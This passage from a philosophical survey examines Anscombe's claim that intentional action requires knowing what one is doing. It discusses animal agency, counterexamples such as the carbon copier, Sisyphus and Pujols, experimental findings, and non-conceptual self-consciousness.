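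*Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes* points out that by "knows" Anscombe means that the agent can give these descriptions herself. The cat can't describe anything, so it seems that there is no description under which it is carrying out an intention, and that it doesn't act intentionally. One could reply that the claim about knowledge covers only human beings, since the section of *Intention* where it appears is about events that humans bring about. But we still need to know where the descriptions come from in the cat's case, and why we should use the word "intentional" for both humans and cats.

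Anscombe came back to the problem in a later paper, "Under a Description". Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, quotes her example of a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed. Someone has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a sticky substance for trapping birds. The bird means to land on the twig and doesn't mean to land in bird-lime, so its single landing is intentional under one description and not under the other, like Vashti's action when she cracks the egg and wakes the baby. Anscombe says this doesn't require the bird to have any thoughts about descriptions, and that its not being a language-user "has no bearing on this". She suspects that people who find it puzzling imagine the description must somehow be written inside the agent. Marcus finds this an odd charge, because Anscombe herself holds that a human being can have an intention only if she can express it.

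Wittgenstein called a cat's stalking the "natural expression" of an intention, and Anscombe replied that, by the same reasoning, a car that stalls would be expressing the fact that it is about to stop. Aucouturier (2021), in *Emotions, intentions and their expressions*, explains the reply by comparing intentions with emotions. A frightened person can scream or say "I'm scared", and the two serve much the same purpose. But no natural behaviour serves the purpose of saying "I'm going to the cinema tonight", which tells the hearer about something the speaker has yet to do. On this view, the cat cannot state its intention, although anyone can see what it is.

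### Keeping the word for human beings

We could remove the conflict by giving up the claim that animals act intentionally. *From Practical Knowledge to Forms of Life* (Castañón Schroder, 2025) reconstructs Donald Davidson's argument for doing so. Davidson held that to have a belief, one must understand that beliefs can be true or false. He thought we get this contrast between how things are and how somebody takes them to be only by talking with others who may interpret things differently. So a creature without language has no beliefs. Since he also held that intentional actions are those we can explain by the agent's beliefs and desires, such a creature performs no intentional actions either. On this view, we may still explain the cat's behaviour by what it "believes", but this is only a convenient way of talking.

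John Searle replied with a version of the cat example. Suppose the bird hides in a tree, where the cat can no longer see or smell it, and the cat stays below, ready to attack. The cat's behavior is hard to make sense of unless it believes that the bird is still up there. That belief is true if the bird is in the tree, and the cat doesn't need a further thought about whether it is true. Castañón Schroder adds that Davidson describes a kind of belief that belongs to human conversation, so it is unsurprising that animals lack it, though they may still have beliefs of another kind.

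A milder proposal is that "intention" applies to animals only in a secondary sense. Donald Gustafson suggested in 1971 that we learn the word from people, who can tell us what they are doing, and then extend it to animals by observing them. Aucouturier replies that we may well need to observe a cat to know what it intends, but that this doesn't mean we infer its intention by comparing it with ourselves. Anscombe says that we *naturally* ask why the cat is slinking and answer that it is stalking the bird.

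Both proposals preserve the knowledge condition by denying that animals act intentionally in the full sense. But they dismiss what Anscombe says about the cat and the bird, and her followers have mostly looked for a better account.

### Does reason add to animal action or transform it?

Much of this work draws on Matthew Boyle's distinction between two views of rationality. On an *additive* view, the capacities that make us rational are added to a mind that would make sense without them. On a *transformative* view, having reason changes the nature of our other capacities, so that even perceiving and desiring are different in a rational creature. A comparison that Anton Ford makes in another context helps illustrate the difference. We can understand coffee and milk separately and then combine them to get coffee with milk. But we can't get a horse by adding something to an animal in general,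 since a horse is one way of being an animal.

Imagine a woman with a camera creeping up on the same bird as the cat. On an additive view, she is doing what the cat does, and she can also say so and think about whether it is a good idea. On a transformative view, both are stalking the bird, but there is no common core to which her further abilities are added.

The additive view is awkward for the conceptual reading. If the woman and the cat share a core that is enough to make both their actions intentional, her conceptual knowledge of what she is doing seems unnecessary for acting intentionally. The transformative view avoids this problem but makes it harder to see why we should call both actions intentional. Boyle himself writes that we are the only creatures that act intentionally.

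### Marcus on articulation

Marcus accepts a transformative view but denies that only rational creatures act intentionally or have practical knowledge. Martin Gustafsson seems to hold that only they have practical knowledge, which Marcus considers a misreading of Anscombe. She says that the cat can't *express* any intentions or any knowledge of its action, and since she clearly thinks it has intentions, she presumably thinks it has the knowledge too. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because a man who can't express any knowledge of Greek may simply not have any.

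Marcus's main argument doesn't depend on the text. The right ventricle of the heart pumps blood into the pulmonary artery in order to get it to the lungs, and fails if the blood doesn't arrive, but nobody thinks the ventricle intends anything. Marcus thinks the cat is different because it acts in the light of what it knows. It slinks towards the tree in the light of the fact that there is a bird on the branch, and one can act in the light of a fact only if one knows it. He then applies the same principle to the cat's own action. The cat slinks when it could scramble, and keeps out of the bird's line of sight, because it is stalking the bird. So it also acts in the light of the fact that it is stalking the bird, and must know this too. It doesn't learn this by watching itself. Simply by stalking, it can fit its other movements to what it is doing, and this makes the knowledge practical.

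The last step of the argument is open to doubt. The cat certainly keeps low because it is stalking the bird, but this may mean only that it is after the bird and can see which way the bird is looking. That would be enough to explain its route. We don't have to add that the cat also takes account of a fact about itself, as it does of the branch. A ventricle has no knowledge of any kind, so comparing the cat to one can't show which kind of knowledge a cat needs.

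If Marcus is right, though, cats and people have a good deal in common. We can describe the actions of both as a series of means and ends, both have perceptual knowledge, and both know what they are doing. But a cat's intention exists only in its behaviour. The woman can decide on Monday to photograph the bird on Saturday and not give it another thought until then. She has the intention all week, although she is doing nothing to carry it out. Marcus thinks no cat can have a "pure intention" like this. He counts waiting and hiding as behaviour, and a cat that is being held back still intends to catch the bird while it struggles to get free. But when it is no longer doing anything about the bird, it no longer intends to catch it.

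He attributes the difference to articulation, our capacity to put things into words. In his view, a human intention is a judgment that something is to be done, and a judgment can last while we think about other things. Because we can state our aims, we can also ask whether they are worth having.

This capacity also changes how an agent's means and ends are connected. In general, an agent who intends an end also intends whatever she believes is necessary for it. If the only way to the bird is along the wall, a cat that means to catch it will go along the wall. People are less reliable. Marcus imagines Alan, a graduate student who has to submit his dissertation in the morning to get the job of his dreams. At three o'clock, in despair, he pours a pot of coffee over the laptop with the only copy on it. Marcus follows Christine Korsgaard in thinking that someone like Alan may still have his aim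 and know what it requires, but have lost sight of both for the moment. When we are thinking clearly, we take the necessary means because we understand that we can't get what we want without them. The cat understands no such principle, but it can't do what Alan did either, because if it won't go along the wall, it is no longer trying to catch the bird.

Cats may not be this simple. Suppose a dog chases the cat away, and an hour later the cat returns to the same spot and crouches again. It may have wanted the bird all along, or it may have formed the aim afresh. Marcus says he is distinguishing two forms of agency and does not insist that all other animals lack the form we have. But if even one animal without language could keep an aim while not acting on it, articulation could not be what makes this possible.

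On Marcus's account, the knowledge condition applies to all intentional action, but only human beings need language and judgment to meet it. He also means "intentional" to have at least a continuous sense across humans and animals. The difficulty is then to explain what "knows" means for a cat. For Marcus, a person knows what she is doing by knowing her own judgment about what to do. Cats make no such judgments, and he admits that their practical knowledge remains a puzzle. Without an account of it, we can't tell whether the cat and the woman meet the same condition or two conditions with the same name. A defender of the self-representation reading could reply that the cat represents its own stalking without concepts, but Marcus does not propose this.

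### The animal's form of life

Castañón Schroder agrees that we can describe animal and human actions in the same way. For example, his dog moves its feet to get onto the bed, and gets onto the bed to lie down next to him. But he thinks the steps of a human action are held together by the agent's self-conscious grasp of her own means and ends. Dogs and cats have no such grasp, so their actions are unified through our judgments about their *form of life*, or how animals of their kind live.

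He takes this idea from Michael Thompson's account of "natural-historical judgments", such as "the cat has four legs". These are not statistics, and a cat that has lost a leg does not refute them. Thompson argues that we already rely on such judgments when we say what a living thing is doing. For example, a chameleon changes colour for camouflage or to signal to others, whereas some amphibians do so mainly to control their temperature. We cannot tell which of these is happening from the skin alone, without knowing something about how the animal lives.

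Similarly, a cat might crouch and slink because it is hurt, but we see it as stalking because cats hunt birds this way. Castañón Schroder notes that "because he is a dog" can be a reasonable answer to the question of why a dog runs in circles after eating. "Because she is human" would not explain why the woman is creeping along with a camera. His account also allows for mistakes. When his dog goes too near the edge of the bed and falls off, it acts defectively by the standard of how dogs live, so we don't say that it fell intentionally.

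Martin Gustafsson had already made a related proposal about Anscombe's bird. He thought that when we say the bird landed in order to peck at seed, we rely on the idea that pecking at seed is good for its kind of bird, and that otherwise we might just be projecting our own ideas onto it. Richter objects that we can often see what an animal is trying to do without knowing what is good for it, or even what species it is. A dog may chase a ball, which does it no particular good as a dog, or try to eat chocolate, which can poison it.

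Castañón Schroder can avoid part of this objection, since he appeals to what dogs do and not to what is good for them. But animals also do things that aren't part of the natural history of their species. Marcus mentions a cat that paws open a cupboard because it knows where the treats are. To explain this, we would need a very general judgment, such as that cats go after food, and most of the explanation would then come from watching this particular cat.

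The form of life is also a problematic way to separate what an animal does intentionally from what it does not. "The cat sheds its hair" is as good a natural-historical judgment as "the cat stalks birds", yet no cat sheds its hair intentionally. Castañón Schroder is concerned with conscious action, which may rule out shedding, but then the distinction depends on consciousness rather than the form of life. An unintentional action also need not be defective. Richter gives the example of someone who takes money from the nearest cash machine, which happens to be the second one ever installed in the city. The person doesn't intentionally use the second one ever installed, but nothing has gone wrong. In the same way, a bird might unintentionally land on the oldest twig in the garden without anything going wrong.

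On this account, the knowledge condition holds only for human action, because it requires the *agent* to know what she is doing, and in the cat's case we make the relevant judgment. The account is more plausible if it says that the cat's way of life unifies its movements and that our judgments allow us to recognize this unity. It would be strange if it implied instead that cats stalked nothing until there were people to make judgments about them.

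"Intentional" could still have one meaning. Castañón Schroder treats human and animal action as two kinds of action, neither more basic than the other. A cat stalking a bird is not failing to do what people do. This counts against the alternative, which Gustafsson had also considered, that animal action is like an invalid inference, which we understand as a failed version of a valid one. If neither kind of action is more basic, "intentional" can apply to both even though different things make them intentional, just as "animal" applies to both horses and dogs.

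### Means and ends without self-consciousness

*An Anscombean Approach to Animal Agency* (2018), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, starts from the structure of action. On this approach, we may not need to appeal to an animal's knowledge of itself or to our judgments about its species. The thesis argues that comparative psychologists and philosophers of animal minds tend to take the notion of action for granted, and so fail to explain how animals' activities are organized as means to ends. It adapts Anscombe's theory to treat animal agency as a distinctive kind of material process, different from both the growth and self-maintenance of plants and the self-conscious action of mature human beings.

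*Intention* contains much of what an account like this would need. Anscombe says that when she sets out a piece of practical reasoning in full, she is describing an order, not a psychological process. People rarely run through the steps in their heads. If she is right, we can't deny that a cat's movements have this order just because the cat doesn't run through the steps either. It crouches to get close to the bird, and gets close to catch it. Similarly, the bird intentionally lands on the twig but not in the bird-lime, because only landing on the twig is a step towards the seed. We can say this without asking what the bird thinks about itself.

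The order of descriptions can't be enough for intention, because we can give wider descriptions of all sorts of things. As Castañón Schroder observes, a volcano that is heating up may also be on its way to erupting. A plant is a harder case, since its roots grow down to reach water and this seems to be what they are for. Anscombe therefore adds the cat's perception of the bird, and what the cat does if it catches the bird. If the bird hops to the left, the cat can see this and turn. The roots may also change direction, but they don't perceive the water.

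This approach comes closest to giving "intentionally" a single meaning. Richter interprets Anscombe similarly, holding that human and animal intentions differ only in that people can express theirs. But the knowledge condition doesn't apply to all intentional action, since the cat has to know where the bird is but not that it is stalking it.

It is then less clear why a human being should have to know what she is doing to act intentionally. One answer comes from Schwenkler's point that Vashti's movements alone leave open what she is making and what it is for. A cat's purposes are usually close at hand and plain from its behaviour and surroundings. Many human purposes are not, so we may need the agent's own knowledge to settle what she is doing. But this answer doesn't cover simple actions such as swatting a fly, where Vashti's purpose is as plain as the cat's. If the cat can stalk a bird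 intentionally without conceptual self-knowledge, it is hard to see why Vashti should need any to swat the fly. Someone with a transformative view could reply that even swatting a fly is an exercise of reason in a creature that has it. They would then have to show that Vashti's knowledge makes her action intentional, and doesn't just accompany it.

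## Cases of acting intentionally without knowing it

Vashti normally knows that she is swatting the fly, but perhaps she doesn't need to know this to swat it intentionally. Several philosophers argue that the knowledge condition is false of adult humans as well as cats, because people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. They add that this may even be common.

### The carbon copier

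Davidson imagines trying to make ten carbon copies by pressing on the page as he writes. The lowest sheets may come out blank, and he can't see them while he is writing. "I do not know, or believe with any confidence, that I am succeeding", he says, but if he is making ten copies, he is certainly doing it intentionally. He was arguing against the view that we must believe we are doing what we intend. Since we can't know something without believing it, the example also counts against the knowledge condition.

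The copier still knows that he is writing, so he meets Davidson's weaker requirement of knowing what he is doing under some description. But the original condition requires someone who is intentionally making ten copies to know that he is making ten copies.

Michael Thompson tries to save the original condition. As Shepherd and Carter explain, he stresses that it concerns what a person is doing, not what she has done. Normally the copier could check the bottom sheet and try again if it was blank, so he would know all along that he was making ten copies. Thompson thinks that if the copier has only one attempt, he is like someone buying a lottery ticket. Will Small compares him to a slow, untrained runner who attempts a four-minute mile. If the copier or the runner succeeds, he does so by luck, and so not intentionally in the relevant sense.

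The comparison with a lottery seems unfair, because the copier, unlike a ticket holder, can improve his chances by pressing harder. But our judgment about him probably depends on how good his chances are, which we don't know. Piñeros Glasscock thinks that such an unusual case can't settle the matter. Most philosophers believe that knowledge requires belief, despite a few odd examples in which somebody seems to know something without believing it. Defenders of the knowledge condition can treat the copier the same way.

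### A series of small changes

Piñeros Glasscock therefore argues from the nature of knowledge, adapting Timothy Williamson's argument that hardly any conditions are *luminous*. A condition is luminous if nobody can be in it without knowing that they are. Pain might seem to be an example. Piñeros Glasscock's version of the knowledge condition makes intentional action luminous, because it requires the agent to know that she is acting intentionally.

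In an example that Beddor and Pavese quote, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with water from the river Acheron. At noon the water is clean, but it slowly gets dirtier, and by midnight it is much filthier than the floors. Sisyphus keeps mopping to defy Hades. At noon he is sure he is cleaning the floors, but he gradually loses confidence, and at midnight he is certain he is making them dirtier.

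The argument relies on the premise that knowledge must be *safe*, meaning that if I know something, I couldn't easily have been wrong about it. In *Action and Luminosity*, on the Blog of the APA, Piñeros Glasscock illustrates this with the well-known example of a field full of fake barns. If I happen to point at the only real barn and say "That's a barn", I am right, but I don't know it, because I could easily have pointed at a fake. Similarly, Sisyphus can't tell what he is doing at one moment from what he is doing a millisecond later. If he stopped cleaning the floors within the next millisecond, his belief that he is cleaning them now could easily have been false. So if he knows at one moment that he is intentionally cleaning the floors, he must still be intentionally cleaning them a millisecond later.

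We can now reason as follows:

1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
2. By the knowledge condition, he knows at noon that he is intentionally cleaning them.
3. By the safety premise, he is still intentionally cleaning them a millisecond later.
4. By the knowledge condition again, he knows this as well.
5. If we repeat the last two steps about 43 million times, we reach the conclusion that he is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight.

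But at midnight he isn't cleaning the floors at all. Piñeros Glasscock concludes that the knowledge condition is false.

This argument differs from the old puzzle in which we remove one grain at a time from a heap of sand and never find the point at which it stops being a heap, though the two may sound alike. If Sisyphus *knows* at a given moment that he is cleaning the floors, the safety premise implies that he will still be cleaning them a millisecond later. It doesn't imply this for moments at which he lacks that knowledge. So the premise allows a last moment at which he cleans the floors intentionally, as long as he doesn't know at that moment that he is cleaning them. The knowledge condition rules out such a moment.

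One could reject the safety premise, which Selim Berker has objected demands too much of knowledge. Another reply is that a person can be doing something without succeeding. Piñeros Glasscock considers a protester who shouts at a prize-giving until guards drag her away and lock her in a cell miles from the audience. Someone might say she is still making herself heard to the audience, though without success. He answers that a person can be crossing a road without ever reaching the other side, but not in the middle of a desert with no road for miles.

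He thinks the argument also refutes Davidson's weaker requirement. Suppose scientists give you a drug at noon that will paralyse your fingers over about three hours. They blindfold you and ask you to keep moving one finger. At noon you know that you are moving it. By five o'clock you know that you aren't, because you remember what they told you, although it feels just as if you were. By the same reasoning, at some point in between you are moving your finger intentionally without knowing it, and there seems to be no more basic description of what you are doing.

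You might still know that you are *trying* to move it. Piñeros Glasscock replies that our intentions aren't luminous either. Someone might firmly intend at noon to go to a party at nine, spend the afternoon on the sofa thinking about it, and slowly lose all desire to go. At some point she will still intend to go but not know that she does.

But she isn't doing anything about the party as she sits there. To refute Davidson's requirement, we need a moment when someone is acting intentionally and doesn't know what she is doing under *any* description. The person with the numb finger may know throughout that she is trying to move it. Piñeros Glasscock thinks his argument extends easily to attempts, and perhaps an attempt that gradually comes to an end would include such a moment. But by then the person would also have to have stopped knowing what she was doing under every other description.

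### Knowing what one is doing, but not that it is intentional

Beddor and Pavese agree that the argument refutes Piñeros Glasscock's version of the knowledge condition, but they defend a weaker one. They hold that someone who acts intentionally must know what she is doing, and know it in virtue of knowing how to do it, but needn't know that she is doing it *intentionally*. If Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors at noon, then, we can infer only that he knows he is cleaning them. The safety premise implies that he is still cleaning them a millisecond later, but not that he is still doing so intentionally, so we can't apply the knowledge condition a second time.

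On this account, Sisyphus at some moment stops cleaning the floors intentionally, though he is still cleaning them, because he no longer knows that he is cleaning them. This is rather surprising, since he is mopping for the same reasons and in the same way as he was a millisecond earlier. Beddor and Pavese explain why knowledge makes this difference by arguing that we do things intentionally only if we are in control of what we are doing, and that control consists in knowing what we are doing through exercising our know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose and a clumsy person who trips may both know that they are tumbling, but only the clown knows it through knowing how to tumble.

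They also describe the goddess Artemis shooting at what looks like a deer. It is a papier-mâché model, but her arrow goes through it and hits a real deer behind it. She has a justified true belief that she is shooting a deer, but she doesn't know it, and she doesn't shoot the deer intentionally.

This defence conflicts with Anscombe's view that some actions, such as greeting someone or getting married, are *essentially* intentional, so that nobody can do them unintentionally. If she was right, the argument works against the weaker condition too. Beddor and Pavese imagine Diogenes greeting souls as they arrive in the Underworld, one every minute from nine in the morning. His greetings become more and more half-hearted, and at midnight he doesn't greet the last soul at all. If he knows that he is greeting one soul, the safety premise implies that he greets the next. If greetings are always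 intentional, he greets that soul intentionally, and so, by the weaker condition, he knows that he is doing it. Repeating these steps leads to the false conclusion that he greets the last soul.

Beddor and Pavese respond by denying that any actions are essentially intentional. Their example is Glen, who is visiting a country where people greet each other by waving their right hand and find a left-handed wave offensive. A mischievous taxi driver tells him the opposite. Glen sees an acquaintance and means to wave his left hand, but mixes up his hands and waves his right. The acquaintance smiles and greets him back. Beddor and Pavese think that Glen greets him, and intends to, but doesn't do so intentionally, because he got it right by pure luck.

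We might equally say that Glen greeted his acquaintance intentionally and that his only mistake was using the wrong hand. Beddor and Pavese have a stronger case with telephoning, another of Anscombe's examples, since people sometimes call each other accidentally by sitting on their phones. But they need to show that every kind of action can be done unintentionally. A single exception that could fade gradually, as Diogenes's greetings do, would revive the argument.

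### Success against the odds

Shepherd and Carter argue that even the weaker condition is false. They think the carbon copier is a poor counterexample because it isn't clear how much control he has, so they use people who clearly have control. In 2003, the baseball player Albert Pujols got a base hit in about 36 per cent of his official turns at bat, when the average was about 26 per cent. Suppose he swings with exquisite control, believes that he is getting a hit, and gets one. Shepherd and Carter think he gets the hit intentionally, because his success is due to his skill and years of practice. But he doesn't know, as he swings, that he is getting a hit, because he fails nearly two times out of three. They conclude that intentional action is compatible with a higher risk of failure than knowledge is.

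The same is true of more ordinary activities. In one of their examples, Beth hates spilling egg and tries to crack each egg cleanly, without letting any run down the side of the bowl. She often fails, but when she succeeds, she seems to do so intentionally. She may know that she is cracking an egg without knowing that she is cracking it cleanly.

One could object that knowledge doesn't have to be safe. Shepherd and Carter reply that other accounts of knowledge give the same result. On Ernest Sosa's view, knowledge comes from a reliable ability to form true beliefs, and Shepherd and Carter suggest that the reliability required is closer to 90 per cent than to Pujols's average. Pavese has proposed elsewhere that an agent need only know that she is *likely* enough to succeed. Shepherd and Carter respond with the example of Ticha, a good basketball player who underrates herself. She takes a shot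 with a 50 per cent chance of going in, thinks the chance is about 25 per cent, and scores. She seems to do this intentionally, although her belief about her chances is false and so can't be knowledge.

Insisting that Pujols intentionally swings but doesn't intentionally get a hit, because a hit is partly up to the fielders, would mean that people rarely do anything difficult intentionally. Schwenkler's reply is more moderate. He agrees that the knowledge condition has exceptions, but he thinks they are unusual and that knowing what one is doing is still the paradigm of intentional action. Shepherd and Carter answer that this paradigm would suit angels better than animals like us, who often act with only a moderate chance of success.

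They accept that these cases leave room for Davidson's weaker requirement, since Pujols does know that he is swinging. In another paper, *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, Carter and Shepherd (2023) argue against a similar requirement, that an agent must know she is taking some means to her end. The footballer Megan Rapinoe might score by putting a certain spin on the ball, which she might get right only 65 per cent of the time. They see no reason to think that, if we keep asking how she does it, we must eventually reach something she does with no risk of failure. This is plausible for the spin, but less so for kicking the ball, which a professional hardly ever fails to do.

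The paper also criticises Beddor and Pavese's account of control. Carter and Shepherd change the story of Artemis so that the field has ten real deer, nine of them protected by invisible force fields. She happens to shoot at the tenth and hits it. As with the fake barns, she could easily have been wrong, so she doesn't know that she is shooting a deer. But her shot seems as well controlled as any other. Carter and Shepherd also suspect that the account is circular, because it explains control by the exercise of know-how, which is naturally explained as carrying out an intention with control.

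### Two thresholds

Kelley (2024), in *Separating Action and Knowledge*, tries to explain why philosophers keep finding counterexamples to the knowledge condition. Kelley uses *warrant* to mean whatever distinguishes knowledge from mere true belief. Warrant and control both come in degrees, and a true belief needs enough warrant to be knowledge, just as an action needs enough control to be intentional. If the knowledge condition is true, anyone with enough control to be doing something intentionally must also have a belief about it with enough warrant to be knowledge. Kelley thinks this is unlikely, because different considerations determine how much of each is enough.

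In her view, the threshold of control depends on ethics, by which she means all our assessments of what people do. We use the concept of intentional action partly to pick out behaviour for which we can assess people, so the threshold depends on how much we need to be able to assess them. As evidence, she cites an experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer in which 40 undergraduates read three stories about Fred, who has to enter a ten-digit code he doesn't know and guesses it correctly. The table shows how many thought he acted intentionally.

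| Result of Fred's guess | Intentionally entered the correct code | Intentionally brought about the result |
|---|---|---|
| He causes a nuclear explosion | 67% | 83% |
| He prevents a nuclear explosion | 38% | 73% |
| He wins a million dollars | 20% | 33% |

Fred has the same tiny chance of guessing correctly in each story, so people seem to require less control when the moral stakes are higher. Beddor and Pavese use the story in which he prevents the explosion to support their own view, because they think he clearly doesn't enter the correct code intentionally. Most of the students agreed with them about the code, but nearly three quarters thought he intentionally prevented the explosion. The experiment was small, and Kelley admits that the answers might show only when people find it appropriate to *call* something intentional.

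The stakes may affect knowledge too, since some philosophers think that we need more evidence to know something when a mistake would have serious consequences. But as Kelley points out, high stakes would then make it harder for Fred to know that he is preventing the explosion, while they seem to make it easier for him to prevent it intentionally. If somebody offered him another way to shut down the reactor, he would be foolish to refuse on the assumption that he was already entering the right code.

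Kelley also describes a friend who insults you, intending to hurt your feelings and knowing that he is doing so. If he lost some of his evidence that the insult was working, so that he still believed he was hurting you but no longer quite knew it, we would judge him in much the same way.

Different considerations determine the thresholds, but that doesn't prove that people can have enough control without enough warrant. If control consists partly in knowledge, as Beddor and Pavese believe, anyone with enough control will also have enough knowledge. Kelley replies that their examples show only that control and knowledge *often* occur together. She gives an example in which someone seems to have control without knowledge. Someone tries to solve a Rubik's cube for the first time, within a time limit, and has no reason to expect to succeed. But she turns out to have a natural talent for it and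 solves the cube in time. She seems to have been solving it intentionally all along, though at first she had no right to believe that she was.

### Experiments on skill and habit

Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020), in *Intentional action without knowledge*, tested whether non-philosophers accept a slightly weaker version of the knowledge condition, that we do something intentionally only if we know *or are aware* that we are doing it. They ran two online studies, each with 250 adults in the United States. Each participant read one of five stories and rated three statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

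The first study was about skilled actions. In one story, Andy, who makes 92 per cent of his basketball free throws, is practising in a gym. Just as the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts off the power and thunder claps loudly. The ball goes in, but he can't see or hear it. The second study was about habits. In one story, Suzy locks her door on her way to work, as she does every morning. She is thinking about her day and is "completely unaware" of locking it, and she has to walk back from her car to check.

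| Average rating | Did it intentionally | Knew she or he was doing it | Was aware of doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled actions | 5.06 | 2.38 | 2.20 |
| Habitual actions | 4.88 | 3.32 | 3.05 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so participants tended to agree that Andy and Suzy acted intentionally and to deny that they knew what they were doing. The other stories produced similar results, except for one about minigolf, where the rating for acting intentionally was not significantly above the midpoint, and one about turning on an oven, where the rating for knowledge was not significantly below it. Vekony and colleagues describe these as majority views, but the average ratings they report don't show what percentage of people agreed. Many people in the second study gave a rating of 4 or more for knowledge or awareness. Among the 133 who clearly denied both, the average rating for acting intentionally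 was 4.38, slightly but significantly above the midpoint.

The story about Andy is weaker evidence than it seems. He has already let go of the ball when the lights go out, so the darkness affects what he can find out afterwards, not what he knew as he threw. Since he makes 92 per cent of his shots, he may have known then that he was sinking this one, at least by the reliability standard Shepherd and Carter suggest.

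Suzy is a better counterexample because she is unaware of what she is doing *while* she is doing it, as people often are when they drive home with their minds on something else. But defenders of the knowledge condition don't usually think the knowledge has to be conscious. If we had stopped Suzy with her hand on the key and asked what she was doing, she would probably have said "Locking the door" without looking. Forgetting it a minute later doesn't show that she didn't know it at the time.

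Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, agrees that distracted drivers are a problem only for views that require agents to be able to state what they know or bring it to mind. He adds the example of cyclists, who normally start a right turn by steering left, though most say the opposite when they explain how to do it. Kearl concludes that the knowledge involved in acting intentionally is an implicit kind of know-how. But a cyclist who gives the wrong explanation still knows that she is turning right, and is wrong only about how she does it. So the example is a counterexample to the knowledge condition only if she is also steering left intentionally.

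Vekony and colleagues don't claim that their results refute the knowledge condition, but they argue that philosophers usually want to understand the ordinary concept of intentional action, and that a theory that departs too far from what ordinary speakers say may have changed the subject. This seems right, and the results suggest that people will call an action intentional without first asking whether the agent knew about it. But the results can't show that the agents in these stories lacked every kind of knowledge. When participants deny that Suzy knew she was locking the door, they may mean only that she wasn't thinking about it, which most defenders of the condition would accept.

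### Requirements other than propositional knowledge

Pujols and Sisyphus are counterexamples only if knowledge leaves little room for error. They would not refute the view that we must *believe* we are doing whatever we are intentionally doing, since Pujols believes that he is getting a hit. The carbon copier is a harder case for that view, because he doesn't believe with any confidence that he is making ten copies. The dog with its bone is also a problem for it if beliefs require concepts.

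Similarly, arguments about safety don't affect the self-representation reading if an agent needs only to represent what she is doing, without concepts and without meeting any particular standard of reliability. But if its defenders call this representation knowledge, they have to explain how it can be reliable enough to count as knowledge in someone who fails as often as Pujols.

Kelley intends her argument to apply to every kind of knowledge, including know-how, but she defends it in detail only for propositional knowledge. She conjectures that it also applies to other kinds, which it would if they too had thresholds that depended on different considerations than the threshold of control does. She admits that this is less obvious for know-how, unless know-how consists in knowing facts. She also allows that intentional action may require some "substantive cognitive access" to what one is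 doing, such as a belief or an intention. We don't assess people for what they do in their sleep, and she thinks this is because they don't represent what they are doing at all, not because they don't know it.

The access reading doesn't require Pujols to know that he is getting a hit, so his case is no objection to it. But if having access to a fact means *knowing* it, a similar problem could arise for an agent's reasons. Suppose a man runs for a bus because it is about to leave, but the timetable he has read is slightly too unreliable for him to know this. He seems to be running just as intentionally as he would be with a better timetable.

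## Knowledge as non-conceptual self-representation

A dog digging for a bone has to fit its movements to its own body. It leans back as the hole gets deeper, throws the earth out behind it, and stops digging when it can get its teeth around the bone. To do this, it needs information about where it is and what it is doing. On the self-representation view, having and using this information can amount to knowing what it is doing, even if the dog has no concept of itself or of digging.

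This reading needs a way of representing oneself that is simpler than thinking "I".

### Why first-person thought can't start with the word "I"

In *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998), José Luis Bermúdez argues that there must be a simpler way to represent oneself, because otherwise we couldn't explain how anyone comes to have first-person thoughts. Explaining them by mastery of the word "I" would be circular, because mastering the word takes more than knowing that it refers to whoever utters it. Vashti could know this rule and still not realize that a remark is about her. If she hears a recording of herself saying "I am hungry" but doesn't recognize her voice, she can work out only that the speaker was hungry. To use "I" as the rest of us do, she has to know that *she* is the speaker, which is already a first-person thought. If such thoughts depended on mastering "I", a child could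 never learn the word, because she would already need them to learn it.

As Kristina Musholt explains in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* (2015), Bermúdez tries to break the circle by finding first-person thoughts that don't require concepts. He looks for states that share three features of ordinary "I"-thoughts: it is no accident that they refer to the thinker, they bear directly on what she does, and they leave no room for *error through misidentification*. If I feel that my legs are crossed, I may be wrong about their position, but I can't normally be right that someone's legs are crossed and wrong only about whose they are. I could easily make that mistake when looking at a photograph.

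Bermúdez finds these features in vision and in *somatic proprioception*, our sense of our own bodies from the inside. A dog sees a bone from where it is standing, and as within reach or out of reach, so what it sees includes information about itself as well as the bone.

The circle doesn't prove that vision and body sense represent the self. Someone could hold that first-person thought is basic and can't be explained in simpler terms. Musholt thinks that such thought develops out of experiences that don't represent the self. But if Bermúdez is right about the circle, nobody becomes able to think about herself just by learning to say "I".

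### Turning one's head

Hurley describes a form of self-consciousness that an animal could have just by moving around and looking. She calls it *perspectival self-consciousness*, which is keeping track of how one's perceptions depend on one's actions.

In her example, I am looking at a cup and intentionally turn my head to the right. The cup shifts towards the left of my visual field, but I don't see it as moving, because I expect that shift when I turn my head. If the cup stayed in the middle of my visual field, I would see it as moving, since it would have to travel round with me to stay there.

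Suppose somebody else turns my head. The cup swings to the left as before. If I am aware of my head turning, I can see the cup as still. If I am not, I may be unable to tell from what I see whether the cup is moving or I am. Hurley compares this with sitting in a train as it starts to move, when the train on the next track can seem to be pulling out.

Finally, suppose I try to turn my head but can't, because my muscles are paralysed. The cup stays where it was in my visual field. If I don't realize that my attempt has failed, Hurley thinks I might see the cup as moving, although neither of us has moved. Similarly, when people with paralysed eye muscles try to move their eyes, the world reportedly seems to jump sideways.

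| What happens | The cup in my visual field | How I see the cup |
|---|---|---|
| I turn my head and the cup is still | Swings left | As still |
| I turn my head and the cup travels round with me | Stays in place | As moving |
| Someone turns my head and I am aware of it | Swings left | As still |
| Someone turns my head and I am unaware of it | Swings left | Possibly as moving |
| I try to turn my head, fail, and don't realize it | Stays in place | Possibly as moving |

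I can't tell from my visual field alone what has moved. I also need information about what I am trying to do and how my body is actually moving. Combining all of this lets me separate changes due to me from changes due to things around me. I make this distinction between self and world just by seeing a stationary cup as stationary, without having to think about myself or have a concept of a self.

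The failed attempt is especially relevant to intentional action. My head hasn't moved, so there is no movement for me to feel, and the mistake comes from what I am *trying* to do. Perspectival self-consciousness therefore involves information about one's own agency as well as the position of one's limbs.

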